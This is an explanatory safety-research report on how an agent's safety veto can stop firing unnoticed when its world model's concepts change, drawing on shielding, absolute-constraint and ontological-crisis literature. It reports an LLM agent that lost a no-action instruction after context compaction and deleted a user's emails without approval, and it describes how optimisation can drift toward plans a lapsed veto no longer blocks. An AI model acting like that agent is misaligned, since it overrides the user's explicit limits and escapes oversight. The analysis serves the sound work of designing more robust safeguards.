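# When a Safety Veto Stops Firing Because the Agent's Concepts Have Changed

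## How a safety veto depends on the agent's world model

A safety veto is a component of an artificial agent that can block a plan no matter how much benefit the agent expects from it. Engineers use vetoes for the few outcomes they want to rule out altogether, such as a robot hitting a person or a tank overflowing. The veto can only act on predictions of what a plan will lead to, and the agent makes those predictions in the terms of its world model. If the agent later adopts a better model with different terms, the veto can remain in place, unaltered, and never block anything again. We call such a veto "lapsed" in this report.

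### The parts of the system

For example, a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse might have a world model that divides the floor into cells and lists the objects in each cell by type: shelf, pallet, forklift, or person. Given a plan, the model predicts which objects will be in which cells at each later moment. Task modules, such as one for delivery routes and another for recharging, propose the plans. A veto sits between these modules and the motors, and its only rule is to block any plan that moves a pallet through a cell containing an object of type "person". The type "person" is this veto's trigger concept, the concept whose presence in a predicted outcome makes the veto fire.

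A task module proposes a plan *p*, and the world model predicts the states *s*₁, *s*₂, … that would follow. A labelling function *f* takes each predicted state and returns the veto's concepts that hold in it. If *f* finds a person in a cell on the pallet's route, the veto blocks *p* and the module has to propose another plan. Otherwise, *p* goes to the motors.

In the warehouse robot, only the labelling function *f* connects the word "person" in the rule to the robot's predictions. It is easy to overlook because it is almost trivial. The model already stores a type for every object, and *f* only has to read it.

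### Why a veto is different from a penalty

A veto ignores the value of a delivery, whereas a penalty for bad outcomes can be outweighed by it. Suppose the designers subtract 1,000 points for hitting a person and award 10 points for an ordinary delivery. The robot will not run anybody over to make one ordinary delivery. But a 1% chance of a collision subtracts only 10 points in expectation, so the robot will take that risk for a delivery worth 11 points, and it will accept a certain collision for one worth 1,001. With a larger penalty, the delivery has to be worth more, but the robot still weighs its value against the harm.

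Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, within reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. They sort safety methods into those that reshape the reward, those that add a separate cost function, and those that block unsafe actions at runtime. They point out that an agent trained only with penalties has no guarantee of safety, even after it stops exploring and takes the actions it has learned to rate best.

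A penalty also depends on a labelling function. If the function labels nothing in the prediction as a collision, a penalty won't subtract the 1,000 points and a veto won't block the action. This dependence matters more for a veto because people install vetoes as the last line of defence and may then take fewer other precautions.

### Three designs

**Shielding** is the most developed version. An early form, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), expresses the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and computes the shield in advance from that rule and a coarse model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of permitted actions or replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe. The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank. The observer function, which serves as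 *f*, reduces the tank's condition to three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second and the valve must hold each setting for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A shield that corrects the learner's choices has to stay on after training, because the finished policy may still choose unsafe actions.

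Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment. If the environment does something the coarse model rules out, the game counts as won by the system. This choice is reasonable, since nobody can compute a defence against a world the model excludes, but it means that the proof of safety doesn't apply outside the model.

Later shields have the same limit. Many now block an action only if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, thresholds of 3% and 5% let a delivery drone learn a route between two buildings, while a threshold of zero made it take the long way around. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a simulated environment, computes the risk of every action in every state, and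 gives the agent a yes-or-no mask at each training step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revises the shield continuously as new data arrive, but the shield is still defined as a map from states to sets of allowed actions, over the same states that the agent's policy uses. New data can change which actions the shield allows in a state, but the definition doesn't provide for replacing the states themselves. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly.

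**Absolute constraints** come from moral philosophy. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes agents that compare acts first by how far they uphold certain duties, and consider how much value the acts produce only to break ties. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, since almost any act carries some tiny risk of killing someone. The agent therefore rounds the expected violation before comparing acts. Suppose one killing counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A one-in-a-million risk on a drive to the shops rounds to zero, so the agent decides by ordinary value. An act with a 30% risk comes to −0.3, so the agent prefers any act that rounds to zero, however much good the riskier act would do. One could build such an agent from two modules, a "maximizer" that pursues reward and a "vetoer" through which all the maximizer's actions must pass.

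Barrington also compares constraining a system with training it to believe something false, for instance that some group of humans is worth more than any number of happier artificial beings. New evidence could overturn such a belief, but it would not undermine a duty that doesn't depend on the belief. This is a good argument, but it only addresses evidence about value. A duty not to kill people still requires something in the agent's predictions to count as killing a person, and Barrington leaves it to the designers to specify the duties precisely.

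Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues divide the work differently in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. In GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), one module derives which types of action are permissible from a ranked set of explicit reasons, which a human overseer or committee, the Moral Advisor, can correct. A second module, built around the original agent, picks a concrete action. A Guard blocks the action if it falls under no permitted type, and may request another choice. In their example, a patient tells an AI therapist of a plan to hurt themselves, the second module proposes dialling a number to report the danger, and the Guard can reject the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service. The Guard's decision again depends on labelling, in this case on whether dialling that number counts as "reporting the risk". Jahn and colleagues say that the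 Guard may reduce to an ordinary shield in some settings. GRACE has proof-of-concept implementations, but the full version and its evaluation are still to come.

### Ontologies and ontology shifts

An ontology here is the set of objects, properties and states that an agent's world model uses to describe the world. The warehouse robot's ontology consists of cells, objects and a short list of types. An ontology shift is a change in that set, which most learning does not involve. If the robot discovers that staff cut through aisle 4 after lunch, it gains a new belief using concepts it already has, persons and cells, and its veto works better as a result.

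Now suppose the robot learns a model that predicts, for every point on the floor, how likely it is that something solid will be there, and how fast and in which direction it will be moving. This model has no cells, no list of objects and no types. It predicts better than the grid did and has no trouble with cases the grid handled badly, such as a forklift's load that overhangs two cells, so the robot has a good practical reason to plan with it. A worker walking down an aisle still appears in the model, as a patch of high occupancy moving at walking pace. But the veto's rule still refers to objects of type "person". What the veto does without any types to check depends on how its designers wrote it.

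Two better-known failures look like this one to an outside observer, because in both a safety rule fails to stop something it clearly should have.

The first is an unfamiliar input described in unchanged concepts. A worker crouching behind a large box may look to the robot's cameras like a pallet. The model still has the type "person" but has failed to apply it. In a real case from 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The car had the concept of a pedestrian and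 its sensors detected Herzberg, but it failed to apply the concept to her. The case shows how much a safety response can depend on a model's object types, but it was not an ontology shift, because the types never changed. Better classification would fix a fault like that, but it would not help the warehouse robot, because its new model has no "person" type to apply.

The second is a rule that drops out of an agent's memory. Agents built on large language models often carry their rules as text in the conversation, and when the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Willison (2026) quotes Summer Yue, who told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and take no action until told to. Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context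 Compaction*, staged the same situation 100 times. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the constraint. Restating the constraint cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that the missing text causes the violations. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0% to 30% after compaction, but there were no violations when the rule survived in the summary. With one of the models, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand and the violation rate was 60%. When Chen put the rule back, the rate was zero.

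That last test separates the two problems fairly well. A forgotten rule takes effect again, often completely, when someone restates it. But repeating "never move a pallet through a cell containing a person" to the warehouse robot would do nothing as long as its predictions contain no cells or persons.

The same is true of more elaborate ways of preserving rules. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe "constraint drift", in which rules weaken as they pass through memory, delegation, tools and optimisation. They propose storing each rule as a cryptographically signed record with an executable test that the system runs before any critical action. This should help a good deal with forgetting and tampering. But their guarantee assumes that each test is sound, meaning it correctly judges the action's effects, and an ontology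 shift can make that assumption false even if every signature remains valid.

### De Blanc's problem

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem as it applies to goals. An agent predicts the results of its actions with "a model, or ontology", and its designers may state its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in that ontology. Let *O*₀ be the old ontology and *U*: *O*₀ → ℝ the utility function. If the agent comes to believe that a new ontology *O*₁ is more accurate, *U* may be undefined for all the states the agent now reasons about. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

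The paper's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent is given a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, or do not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything well defined. The LessWrong wiki entry on the term gives the human parallel of a believer who loses faith in God and whose aims made sense only under their old beliefs.

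De Blanc prefers to handle the crisis by translating new states back into old ones so that the original function still applies. De Blanc also considers stating the goal in terms of raw sensory input, which stays the same whatever the model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, works this way by maximising a reward signal. But designers care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for them that the agent may find ways to manipulate.

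De Blanc's argument extends easily to vetoes. If a function *V*: *O*₀ → {permit, block} replaces *U*, then *V* is undefined on the new states for the same reason. But de Blanc did not make this extension, and little has been written about what an ontology shift does to a veto as such. Most of what can be said comes from applying arguments about goals, and results about shields and classifiers, to a case they were not written to address.

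De Blanc held that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan at all. This makes sense for a goal, because an agent with no usable utility function cannot rank its options. But the warehouse robot's task modules can still rank routes by time and battery charge with the new model, probably more accurately than before. Unless the designers made the robot halt when its veto has no input, the deliveries continue and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

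## The ways in which a veto stops firing

An ontology shift breaks a veto's labelling function but leaves its rule unchanged. This makes a lapsed veto hard to detect, because the rule is the part that people read, audit and prove theorems about.

### The rule and its labels

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for agents that learn to play Atari games. Their safety rule is a formula built from yes-or-no propositions, for example

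¬collision ∧ (red-light ⇒ stop),

which means "don't collide, and stop if the light is red". A labelling function *L* gives the set of propositions that hold in each state *s*. "Collision" is true in *s* exactly when it belongs to *L*(*s*), and "not collision" is true exactly when it does not. A predicted future counts as safe if every state in it satisfies the formula.

The warehouse veto uses one proposition, "person-on-route", and its rule is ¬person-on-route. Let *S*₀ be the set of states in the grid model. The labelling function *f* maps each state in *S*₀ to either {person-on-route} or the empty set. The veto permits a plan if *f* returns the empty set for every state the plan leads to. Now suppose the robot replaces *S*₀ with *S*₁, the states of the model that stores only occupancy and motion. The rule doesn't refer to states, so it stays the same, but *f* is undefined on *S*₁ unless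 someone extends it.

Proofs about the rule also still hold, which can be misleading. Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many simulated futures an agent must sample to estimate its chance of staying safe. For an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 99% confidence, their formulas give 265 futures sampled from the real dynamics, or 1,060 sampled from a learned model whose predictions are close enough to the real ones at every step. The theorem for learned models allows for errors in the model's transitions between states, but it assumes that the set of states and the labelling function stay fixed.

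Suppose *L* returns the empty set everywhere after an ontology shift. All 1,060 futures then satisfy the formula, so the agent estimates its chance of staying safe at 100%. The theorem still holds, because 100% is the right answer for those labels.

A stricter threshold would not help. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* permits any action whose risk is at or below the threshold. If no state is marked unsafe, every action has a risk of zero, and the shield permits it even at a threshold of zero.

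A veto's vulnerability to concept change depends on where its labels come from. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, the user normally writes a short Python function that turns each observation into values for the variables of the shield's own model. The function may copy the agent's coordinates or round a continuous position to a cell. This shield doesn't use the agent's world model, so it keeps working when that model changes, as long as the observations keep their format, but its own coarse model also stays the same. Goodall and Belardinelli instead check futures simulated in the agent's learned world model and assume that experts have labelled the states. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes a shield that also approximates the labelling function inside the learned model. The labels then depend on the internal states that training produced, and retraining can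 change what those states mean.

### Five failures in the warehouse

The easiest failure to notice is a query with no defined answer. The old code looks up the objects in a cell and then the type of each one. The new model stores neither, so the program reports an error on the first delivery. The robot then stops or drives on, depending on whether its designers made it block or permit plans that the veto cannot evaluate.

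The same query can also return an empty list. Engineers who replace a component often keep its old interface so that other software keeps working. The new model would then accept a request for the objects in a cell and correctly return none, because it has no objects. *f* treats the empty list as a cell without people. An empty label set also satisfies the example formula, because it does not contain "collision", and without "red-light" there is no duty to stop. Hardware verification engineers call this a vacuous pass and treat it as a sign of a mistake somewhere.

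When there are no labels, the rule "block if the route has the label 'person'" lets every plan through, while "permit only if the route has the label 'clear'" blocks them all.

Suppose someone notices the problem and writes a labelling function for the occupancy model that labels any patch of high occupancy moving at walking pace as a person. The function finds everyone who is walking, but it treats a worker who has stopped to check a delivery note as part of the shelving. This partial match is harder to discover than an empty list, because a tester who walks in front of the robot will see the robot refuse the route.

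A labelling function can also match the wrong thing. Many programs store object types as numbers. If the old model used 4 for people and a later model uses 4 for pallet trucks, the veto will block routes past pallet trucks and permit routes through people. Staff would probably notice that the robot was avoiding pallet trucks, and might well conclude that the veto was too sensitive and relax it.

Finally, the new model may make possible a kind of harm that the old concepts don't cover. The grid model moved pallets from cell to cell and did not represent a load's momentum. The new model can predict that if the robot brakes hard at a corner, the top boxes will slide off into the next aisle, where someone is standing. No person is on the pallet's route, so the rule permits the plan even if *f* labels every state correctly. The veto has not lapsed here, since it was never meant to cover falling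 boxes. But the route planner can now use the new model to find that hard braking saves time, which makes the harm more likely.

Only the undefined query produces an error message. For the others, the operators would have to look for signs in the veto's log, and some of the signs are weak:

| Failure | Error message? | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query has no defined answer | Yes | Failed checks from the first delivery |
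| Empty list | No | Normal checks, but no blocked plans |
| Partial match | No | Somewhat fewer blocked plans |
| Wrong match | No | Plans blocked where nobody was standing |
| Harm with no old concept | No | Nothing unusual |

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis about keeping an agent's goals intact when its model changes, gives a similar warning about goals. If a change of model disrupts how the agent evaluates outcomes, the evaluation may continue without an error but give skewed results.

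### Why a lost goal is easier to notice

De Blanc argued that an agent that loses its goal cannot plan at all, but an agent that loses a veto still can, because a veto only removes plans from its list. When the veto stops firing, the agent can choose those plans too, so its best option is at least as good, by its own measure, as it was before. Suppose a robot's route through aisle 4 takes 40 seconds and the way around takes 65. A working veto sends the robot the long way whenever someone is in the aisle. After the veto lapses, those deliveries arrive 25 seconds sooner, and a manager who looks only at delivery times will think the new model is a success.

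Any search for the best permitted plan will also tend to favour plans that the veto fails to block, because the best option left after a prohibition is often very similar to the forbidden one, according to *Nearest unblocked strategy*.

Experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding* give some evidence that good task performance can hide the absence of a shield. In one, an agent crosses a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another, where an adversary patrols the grid, the unshielded agent did badly at the task as well, and its low reward would have alerted anyone watching. These agents never had a shield to lose, so the comparison with a lapsed veto is indirect, but it suggests that the loss of a veto is hardest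 to notice when the harm has little effect on the agent's measured performance.

Operators also learn little from the fact that a veto hasn't fired. An agent that attempts nothing unsafe acts as if it had no shield, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, so a veto with nothing to block looks the same from outside as one that can no longer block anything. Suppose a working veto blocks one plan a month on average, at random times. It has a chance of *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, of blocking nothing in a given month, so one month without a block is unremarkable. The chance of three such months in a row is about 5%, which might prompt someone to check. If the veto normally fires once a year, the same evidence takes three years to accumulate, and the harm it was meant to prevent may well happen first.

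Goals can also fail without anyone noticing, so they differ less from vetoes than they first appear to. A complicated agent may keep acting after its main goal fails, because its subsystems can continue with their own smaller tasks. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who rates the danger as low when a shift scrambles an agent's utility function so badly that the agent can no longer affect the function's value. He rates it highest for a utility function that has picked up a lot of noise, because people will find the change difficult to detect. Partial damage to a goal is therefore worse than total loss. With a veto, either kind of damage can go unnoticed, and total loss does the most harm because nothing is left to block any plan.

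### The agent that believes only in classical atoms

A thought experiment about goals shows how this could happen even to an ideal reasoner. An agent's designers want as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. They give the agent unlimited computing power but let it consider only worlds made of classical atoms, with no nuclei, electrons or quantum effects. The agent then runs experiments whose results don't fit any simple world of that kind.

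The agent cannot conclude that carbon atoms are made of smaller parts, because none of its hypotheses include such parts. According to Pärnpuu, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written much of the work on this problem, answers that the agent would probably decide that the world is still made of atoms and that something is feeding it an illusion of subatomic particles. The simplest such explanation is a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's sensors. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside the computer, and would care about our world only as a means to that end.

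Allowing the agent to believe in quantum worlds doesn't solve this if its utility function can't recognise diamond in them. Suppose the function returns the same constant *c* for every outcome in a quantum world. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

E[*U* | *a*] = Σ *P*(*w*) *U*(*a*, *w*) + *c* · *P*(quantum),

where the sum runs over the classical worlds *w*. The last term is the same for every action, since nothing the agent does can change which physics is true, so it has no effect on the choice. The agent behaves exactly as if it gave quantum worlds a probability of zero.

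For example, say the agent is 99.9% sure the world is quantum. Plan A would produce 10 diamonds in a classical world and none in a quantum one. Plan B would produce 9 in a classical world and a million in a quantum one. Plan A scores 0.010 plus the constant term and plan B scores 0.009 plus the same term, so the agent picks A.

This argument concerns utility functions, and it needs some changes before it applies to vetoes. Take a veto that blocks a plan when the probability of the forbidden outcome exceeds 5%. Suppose the robot has not yet settled on the occupancy model and gives some weight to each model, and that *f* returns "clear" for every state of the new one. The risk that the veto calculates is

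(weight on the grid model) × (risk according to the grid model) + (weight on the new model) × 0.

A plan might have a 40% chance of hitting someone according to both models. While the robot gives the grid model a weight of 50%, the calculated risk is 20% and the veto blocks the plan. Once the weight has fallen to 10%, the calculated risk is 4% and the veto allows the plan. Below a weight of 5%, the veto would allow a collision that both models predict with certainty. The veto weakens gradually, with each observation that favours the better model. A veto that blocks any risk above zero would work for longer, but it too stops working once the robot discards the grid model.

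The diamond maker consistently ignores quantum worlds in everything it does. The robot's task modules rely on the new model to plan, and only the veto ignores the worlds it describes. The value of the constant also matters for a veto, whereas *c* cancels out when the diamond maker compares plans, whether it is zero or a million. A veto compares a risk with a fixed threshold, so a constant answer of "clear" lets every plan through and a constant answer of "person" stops every delivery.

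### Mild and severe shifts

Some changes of ontology are less drastic than the loss of atoms. Pärnpuu argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of different difficulty. One group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides up the same environment. The other concerns context, where the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings or the use of a concept change.

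The mildest changes of granularity are simple reductions, in which a "bridge law" connects a category in the old model with one in the new, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. If the robot's grid goes from cells one metre wide to cells ten centimetres wide, each old cell corresponds to 100 new ones. A programmer can write the bridge law in a line or two, saying that an old cell contains a person if any of its 100 new cells does.

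A mild shift in an agent's concepts is easy to repair, but if nobody repairs it, it can disable a veto as completely as a severe one. Suppose the agent's map changes from one-metre cells to ten-centimetre cells. Unless someone writes a conversion, code that looks up cell (12, 4) will check a spot 1.2 metres along and 0.4 metres across instead of 12 metres along and 4 across. The veto would then check for people in the wrong part of the building and report no error.

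Multiple realisability, where one higher-level category corresponds to many lower-level arrangements, is a harder problem. Pain, for example, may correspond to different patterns of activity in different brains. In the occupancy model, "person" covers someone walking, kneeling, standing on a ladder or using a wheelchair, and a labelling function based on a list of patterns will miss any that its writer did not think of. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent that knows only one gene combination that produces blue eyes. It would not realise that it had a problem, because it would not know there were other combinations to look for. Similarly, a robot whose function recognises only walking workers would not realise that it was missing the others.

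Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case and follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in describing it. When one general theory replaces another, as Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, their concepts may have no logical relation even where the words stay the same. No bridge law then connects the old concepts to the new, and further observations will not provide one. Pärnpuu concludes that the agent would need some real understanding of both theories.

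This seems too pessimistic for many vetoes. A veto can still work if its labels appear in the same situations as before, even if the old and new concepts differ in meaning, and both theories still have to account for the same observations, as Pärnpuu acknowledges. Whatever physics the robot adopts, an aisle with a worker in it will still differ from an empty one. The difficulty is more serious for prohibitions that depend heavily on a theory, such as "don't deceive the operator", because two models might differ on what counts as deception.

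Changes in environmental context can endanger an agent's goals but often affect its vetoes less. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives commuters to work because this helps the economy, and then learns how large the universe is. On that scale a single trip is worth almost nothing, so the agent may turn to something else. A penalty for hitting a pedestrian could shrink in the same way, but a veto would not, because it doesn't weigh the harm against anything.

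Pärnpuu also suggests testing such changes by trying the goal with both the old model and the new one, and keeping the one with the better success rate. This is sensible for a task but could be disastrous for a veto, because losing the veto can raise the success rate. If the test counted only deliveries, it could select the model in which the robot no longer recognises people.

Social context problems arise when people change the boundaries of a concept. Pärnpuu's example is a health-care agent that defines humans in purely biological terms and then meets patients with artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. Legal and moral uses of "person" have also changed a great deal, and in many countries they once excluded slaves. In these cases the agent's labelling function still does what the designers intended, but people now intend something else. The agent's ontology may not have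 shifted at all. Pärnpuu considers incommensurability harder than the context problems and suggests that simple reductions may be the easiest, but notes that most real cases combine several kinds of problem.

### Better representations come before new physics

The examples about atoms and relativity involve new physics, but an agent that never discovers any can still change its ontology. It only needs a way to represent what it already knows that is more accurate or takes less computation. No practical agent models a warehouse atom by atom. It uses whatever level of description makes its predictions good enough for the computing power it has, and it has a reason to switch whenever it finds a better one. The warehouse robot gave up its grid, without learning any new physics, because the new model predicted movement better.

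In 2016, Pärnpuu thought this was not yet a practical problem. Programmers either designed an agent's representation by hand or kept control of the important settings and tested the results. Stepping in manually was easier than building a system that could safely revise its own model. Pärnpuu expected this to change as agents became better at learning and worked with less supervision.

The first of these conditions is already present in research on shields. Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a world model that learns its own compressed description of the game from screen images. Nobody decides in advance which part of that description will stand for a car or a wall, and retraining may change which part does. People still usually decide when to retrain such a model, so they can check the labels then. They may not get that chance with an agent that revises its model while it works, and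 the wiki entry *Ontological crisis* notes that such changes could go undetected until something goes wrong.

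## Translating new states back into the old concepts

De Blanc prefers to translate new states back into old ones, using a map φ from the new ontology *O*₁ to the old ontology *O*₀. The agent can then value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). This should suit a veto well, because with a good φ the warehouse robot's labelling function *f* could take φ(*s*) as input and work as before. But φ is hard to find when nobody has written down how the two models correspond.

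### How the method works

De Blanc considers models with a finite list of hidden states. When the agent takes action *x*, the model changes state according to a transition matrix *T*ˣ, which holds the probability of moving from any state to any other. The model then gives a sensor reading that depends on the new state, and an output matrix *A* holds the probability of each reading in each state.

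The translation φ is also a matrix, so it can translate a new state as, say, 60% old state 2 and 40% old state 3. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact.

The method uses bisimulation, an idea from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can imitate the other step by step, so that someone who saw only the actions and the readings could not tell them apart. Imitation has to work in both directions, so φ needs a second map that translates old states into new ones. The paper writes this map as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse, and we write it as ψ.

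The agent then has two ways to predict what an action does in a new state. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate the state with φ, apply the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. If the translation is good, the two predictions agree. They should also agree when the agent starts from an old state, and both models should predict the same sensor readings.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far two such answers are apart. For distributions *p* and *q* it is

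*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

which is the average extra surprise of someone who expects *q* when the outcomes really follow *p*. It is zero only if the two are the same. Someone who expects a fair coin to land heads 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.51. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, and looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

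The last two terms follow the paper's explanation in words, because the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit together.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

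The search was simple hill-climbing, which starts from random matrices and keeps making small changes that reduce the sum until no small change helps. Different starts got stuck at different answers. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
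| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end square matches the old square at the same end, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. The old goal gave a utility of 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the rest, so it carries over exactly, giving 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the rest.

But this goal was an easy case, because the agent's sensors identify the right end directly. The inner squares all look alike and differ only in their distances from the ends. We can check how rough the translation is for these squares using the published matrices. A step left from the new middle square always leads to new square 2, but predicting that step through the old model gives this outcome a probability of only 35%, with 51% for the left end and 13% for staying in the middle. No translation could predict the step perfectly, because the old corridor has no square two steps from both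 ends.

### A veto in the corridor

De Blanc translated only a goal, so the veto calculations here are ours. Suppose the designers had forbidden old square 2, perhaps because it has an open hatch in the floor. The second row of the matrix then gives the five new squares the weights 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. If they had forbidden old square 3 instead, the weights would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0.

A veto needs a threshold to turn these weights into a decision. With a threshold of one half, the first veto blocks new squares 2 and 3, while the second blocks only new square 4. The agent may enter the middle square in one case but not the other because of a difference of 0.007.

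We can't learn anything about the corridor from that difference. If we flip both corridors left to right and swap the left and right actions and readings to match, the sum that the method minimises stays the same, so every solution has a mirror image that is just as good. In the mirror image of the published matrix, the middle square is 0.496 of old square 2 and 0.503 of old square 3, which reverses both decisions. Which solution the agent finds could depend on the random numbers at the start of the search.

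A utility function can average over this kind of doubt. If old square 2 had a utility of −10 and the others 0, the middle square would get −5.03 from the published matrix and −4.96 from its mirror image, and few choices would depend on the difference. A veto needs a cutoff, so the same small difference could decide whether it fires.

The result also depends on how the designers divide up their prohibitions. Suppose they forbid old squares 2 and 3 with separate vetoes, each with a threshold of 0.6. Neither veto blocks the middle square, because its weights on those squares are only 0.503 and 0.496. Yet the weights add up to 0.999, so according to φ the middle square is almost certainly one of the two forbidden squares. A single veto covering both would block it. Designers should therefore add up the weights of everything they forbid before they apply a threshold.

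### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let a ban on either old square 2 or old square 3 block the middle square. But a ban on one of the four old squares would then cover two of the five new ones, and the extra square may be safe. This is tolerable in a corridor, but a warehouse robot with doubtful translations for most locations might be blocked too often to make any deliveries.

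Designers can choose a threshold by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. If a needless block does harm *c* and a missed one does harm *h*, blocking is better when the weight is above *c*/(*c* + *h*). A threshold of one half treats the mistakes as equally bad, and a threshold of 0.01 treats a missed block as 99 times worse than a needless one. The result is still a veto, because the designers fix the threshold in advance and the benefit of a particular plan can't change it.

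Another option is to consult several translations and use the most pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers this for competing theories of what is harmful. The agent uses the theory that predicts the highest chance of harm. If one of the theories is right, the true chance is no higher than that. In the corridor, the published matrix and its mirror image are two such theories. The higher of their two weights for the middle square is 0.503 whichever square the designers forbade, so a threshold of one half now blocks the middle square in both cases. This removes the arbitrariness, but again blocks more.

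In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe moves are refused by filters that read the internal state of a learned world model. They group logged moves into cells of similar states and actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse every move in a cell to block the unsafe ones. The "overlap" is the share of all safe moves that fall in mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe moves. The paper proves that such a filter must refuse at least that share of safe moves to block every logged unsafe move. If 300 of 1,000 safe moves are in mixed cells, it must refuse at least 30% of the safe moves.

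The filters they deploy use a trained classifier, which can also distinguish moves within a cell. They set its threshold using held-out unsafe examples, so that the probability of a new unsafe move getting through is at most a chosen value. This bound holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor one refuses more safe moves. It does require new unsafe moves to resemble the examples statistically. An ontology shift doesn't necessarily break this condition, but the designers would need new labelled examples to calibrate the filter on the new model's states.

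How much the filter refuses depends on what information the representation keeps. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a model can discard the information needed to predict a hazard while keeping enough to earn a good average reward. Changing the filter's threshold cannot restore a distinction the model has lost. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels and placed beside the world model, had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

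### Where the method breaks down

De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The warehouse robot meets this condition because it keeps its cameras and wheels when it swaps its grid for the occupancy model, but a robot with a new camera would not. The method also needs finite models with equal time steps, but the occupancy model is continuous.

Size is a worse problem, because a floor of only 100 cells, each either empty or holding one of four types of object, has 5¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. Local optima are also a concern, since they appeared in a corridor of five squares. A poor local optimum might still translate the goal well, if the goal is something the sensors show, but translate the veto incorrectly.

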